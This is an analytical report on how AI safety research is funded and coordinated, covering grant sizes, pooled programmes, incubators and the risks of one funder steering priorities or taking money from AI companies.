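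The remaining funders' grant sizes now fit together quite well. BlueDot offers rapid grants of up to $20,000 and seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects, and Tailwind's grants start at $200,000. BlueDot also introduces people it has funded to Coefficient Giving and Longview. Coefficient Giving used a similar division in the governance call that closed in January. It said that other funders should ideally pay for projects needing less than $200,000 a year, but that a project they had all refused could still apply. This exception helps to keep small projects from being left with no funder to apply to.

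### Pooled programmes

Several funders can also pool money in one programme, so they agree on a subject in advance and researchers write one application. The table uses Manifund's descriptions of the main examples.

| Programme | Who is behind it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and others | More than £27 million |
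| Multi-agent safety call | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency | Up to $10 million |
| AI Forge | Two US government research agencies, working with the government's AI standards centre | About $1.5 million for each award |
| AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies | More than $10 million |

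The UK AI Security Institute has information that most foundations lack, because its staff evaluate leading models before release and can see which safeguards fail. Its separate Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits especially welcomes proposals in the institute's priority areas. The institute aims to decide within four weeks of a full application, which is fast for a government, but it normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. New research groups with no reserves often can't cover salaries while they wait for the money, as a university can.

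The multi-agent safety call offers awards in two tiers, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, for one or two years of work. Its full budget would cover 33 awards of $300,000 or ten of $1 million. The subject looks like a good choice because the experts in the IAPS survey rated it highly and Arb Research counted relatively few outputs on it. Decisions were due in autumn 2026, and the partners had announced no winners by 1 November.

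Pooling also lets funders learn one another's plans before they commit money. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and both organisations support the Alignment Project. He can notice when two of these programmes are about to pay for the same thing, but he may also give all of them the same opinion about what matters.

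A pooled programme can also be fragile. The Frontier Model Forum created its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 and had the Meridian Institute run it. In June 2025 the institute announced its closure, and the Forum took over the fund. The fund named its latest grantees in December 2025 and now seems to be winding down, with the remaining money reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems. Researchers who had planned to apply in 2026 with broader projects had to seek funding elsewhere.

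Funders also sometimes fail to carry out plans they announce. The Navigation Fund, a foundation created by Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the claim is no longer on the foundation's website. A coordinator who believed the announcement would have counted on $20 million a year that never came when planning other grants.

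### Finding people for missing work

Coefficient Giving thinks people are scarcer than money, so it increasingly spends money on finding them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for recruiters to search for founders on behalf of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking teams. Tailwind has added talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Its staff think many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting something of their own.

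Training programmes influence the choice of subject less directly. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, so the subjects newcomers work on depend partly on which mentors take part. MATS has also offered places on Coefficient Giving's technical team, where fellows investigate grants, plan new organisations and help write future calls for proposals. This trains more evaluators, but people who learn the job at the largest funder will probably judge projects by that funder's criteria.

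A few organisations work directly on identifying gaps. Atlas Computing publishes work on gaps that need founders, and someone there mentioned in a comment on the recruitment post that it was hiring a "Fields Strategist". BlueDot publishes "missions", specific projects it would like someone to do with a seed grant. All ten listed in November 2026 were about biosecurity, but BlueDot promised to add AI safety ones. A list of projects is more useful to a founder than a list of research areas, but two founders can easily choose the same mission unless BlueDot marks the ones that are taken.

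Incubators start with people and help them choose an idea, find colleagues and raise money. Here is what four of them have reported. The figures for the first come from Catalyze Impact, and those for Surplus come from its organiser's newsletter, *Find funding fast*. Manifund's bulletin describes the other two.

| Incubator | What it offers | What it has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact, London | Mentors and a network of early funders | 11 organisations in its winter 2024/25 pilot, a number of them with initial funding |
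| Halcyon Futures | Grants of up to $3 million for new nonprofits, and investments in companies | 30 organisations and companies launched, $500 million of later funding, and 200 career changes supported |
| BlueDot's Incubator Week, San Francisco | Five days of work on a pitch, and up to $200,000 | 50 participants and more than $10 million of outside funding |
| Surplus, San Francisco | Three months of seed money, advice and office space for software start-ups that serve the public good | $1.5 million raised for its first group, and 20 founders interviewed |

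Halcyon's $500 million averages nearly $17 million per organisation, but one or two large companies could account for most of it, and Halcyon's work includes cybersecurity and biosecurity. Later funding also shows little about an incubator's effect, since good founders might have raised the money anyway. Incubators could learn more by counting how many of the founders they narrowly rejected went on to start something within two years.

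The incubators may also be starting to compete with one another for founders. In August 2026 EA Funds argued that the field had plenty of ways to find and train people but far fewer ways to start new organisations. Tailwind opened the following month, and in October BlueDot and the company builder Entrepreneurs First announced another programme for founders. If these programmes all recruit from the same few dozen people, the newest ones mostly give those people more offers to choose from.

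EA Funds expects reliable early money to increase the supply of founders, because months of uncertain fundraising put people off. It says that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. Both views could be partly right, and the programmes could test them fairly easily by comparing their applicant lists. A large overlap would suggest that the field needs better ways to create founders before it needs another incubator.

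### What can go wrong when one body sets priorities

Critics of a lead coordinator worry first about its blind spots. Coefficient Giving admits that its technical call favoured familiar subjects, and researchers working on other subjects may have no other funder to try. Its judgement also influences how donors other than Good Ventures spend their money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organisation changed its name to reflect its growing work with several donors. When those donors follow its advice, they don't independently judge which projects to support.

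Coefficient Giving can reply that it accepts ideas from outside its lists, and that other funders can correct a known bias more easily than a hidden one. This reply is good only if some of those funders look elsewhere. The Transformative AI Fund says it will. EA Funds argues that a funder who starts with its own view of what should exist will mostly find projects that somebody has already thought of, and it expects many of its best grants to be ones it wouldn't have known to ask for. But the Transformative AI Fund has about $1 million, while Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $1 billion in a year, so anyone proposing an unexpected project that needs $5 million still has to persuade one of the larger funders.

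A list of favoured subjects also encourages applicants to reshape their plans. This was easy in the 2025 call, since a first application was only 300 words long and Coefficient Giving had said which topics it liked best. Such reshaping is partly the purpose of a call, and the biomedical calls that Myers studied brought winners' papers closer to the funders' aims. But it does harm when researchers change only the wording or drop a better idea. A funder could learn how often this happens by asking applicants what they would do with the same money if there were no list, in a question that evaluators don't see.

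A more serious problem is that AI companies help pay for some of the research meant to keep their products safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft back the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind co-sponsors the multi-agent call. In 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's manager argued for an independent fund partly because companies already employed many of the technical researchers, and people who hope to work for a company may be slow to criticise it.

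The companies do know their own systems best, and sharing a programme with a government and several charities limits what any one of them can demand, but they could still influence which research questions it funds. A programme limited to technical alignment won't pay anyone to investigate whether a company should delay a release, even if it reviews every application fairly. Funders without ties to the companies can cover such work if they know it's missing.

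The OpenAI Foundation has the closest ties to an AI company of any large funder, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI and one of OpenAI's founders runs the foundation's AI resilience team. It may well fund good work that nobody else would have funded, but other funders can't plan around its grants until it publishes them.

Coefficient Giving gives its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a conflict of this kind. The policy, which it announced on 22 October 2026, also covers stakes in biosecurity companies and stakes held by Good Ventures. Manifund reports that, according to the charity, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

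The policy means that Coefficient Giving doesn't profit directly if, for example, a regulation it opposes fails and a company's shares rise. A weaker interest may remain, because Coefficient Giving also makes ordinary grants to the same charity. If it gave less after the shares rose, its donors would save money. It could avoid this by setting its malaria grants without regard to the value of the shares. No such policy can remove friendships between grantmakers and company staff, or the possibility that a grantmaker will later want a job at one of the companies.

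A coordinator may also know too little about the work it is steering. According to *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a grantmaker who joins Coefficient Giving wanting to prioritise an area has a good chance of making a lot of work happen there. One person can therefore help a neglected subject grow quickly, or do as much damage by misunderstanding it. Delegating small grants to BlueDot and paying scouts both move some decisions closer to people with local knowledge.

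In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited a panel of nine organisations to comment on 30 to 35 grants whose possible benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel members could support a grant, oppose it or stay neutral, but could not decide whether it was funded. The fund later said that its earlier messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. Applicants who believed those messages had some reason to worry, because the panel includes organisations in the same field, such as FAR.AI, which has received money from the fund. Advice from experienced organisations is still useful, particularly if the fund asks for facts it can check and excludes the applicant's competitors.

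Any plan for the whole field would suffer from the same lack of knowledge. The nearest thing to such a plan belongs to a single funder, Coefficient Giving. Since 2025, a team there led by Claire Zabel has worked on what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The organisation's other AI teams each cover one subject and plan for a range of arrival dates. An advantage of this division over a single strategy is that if AI develops more slowly than Zabel's team expects, the other teams will have continued the work that takes longer.

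Funders also disagree about who should do this kind of thinking. LTFF's outgoing lead wrote that a shortage of evaluators' time wasn't the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field more urgently needed people who notice important considerations others have missed and act on them, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop such insight. His fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. Its successor has appointed a full-time head, partly to answer applicants faster. A field-wide strategist would face the same choice, since working on strategy full-time would leave time to collect everyone's plans, but the strategist may gradually lose touch with the research those plans are about.
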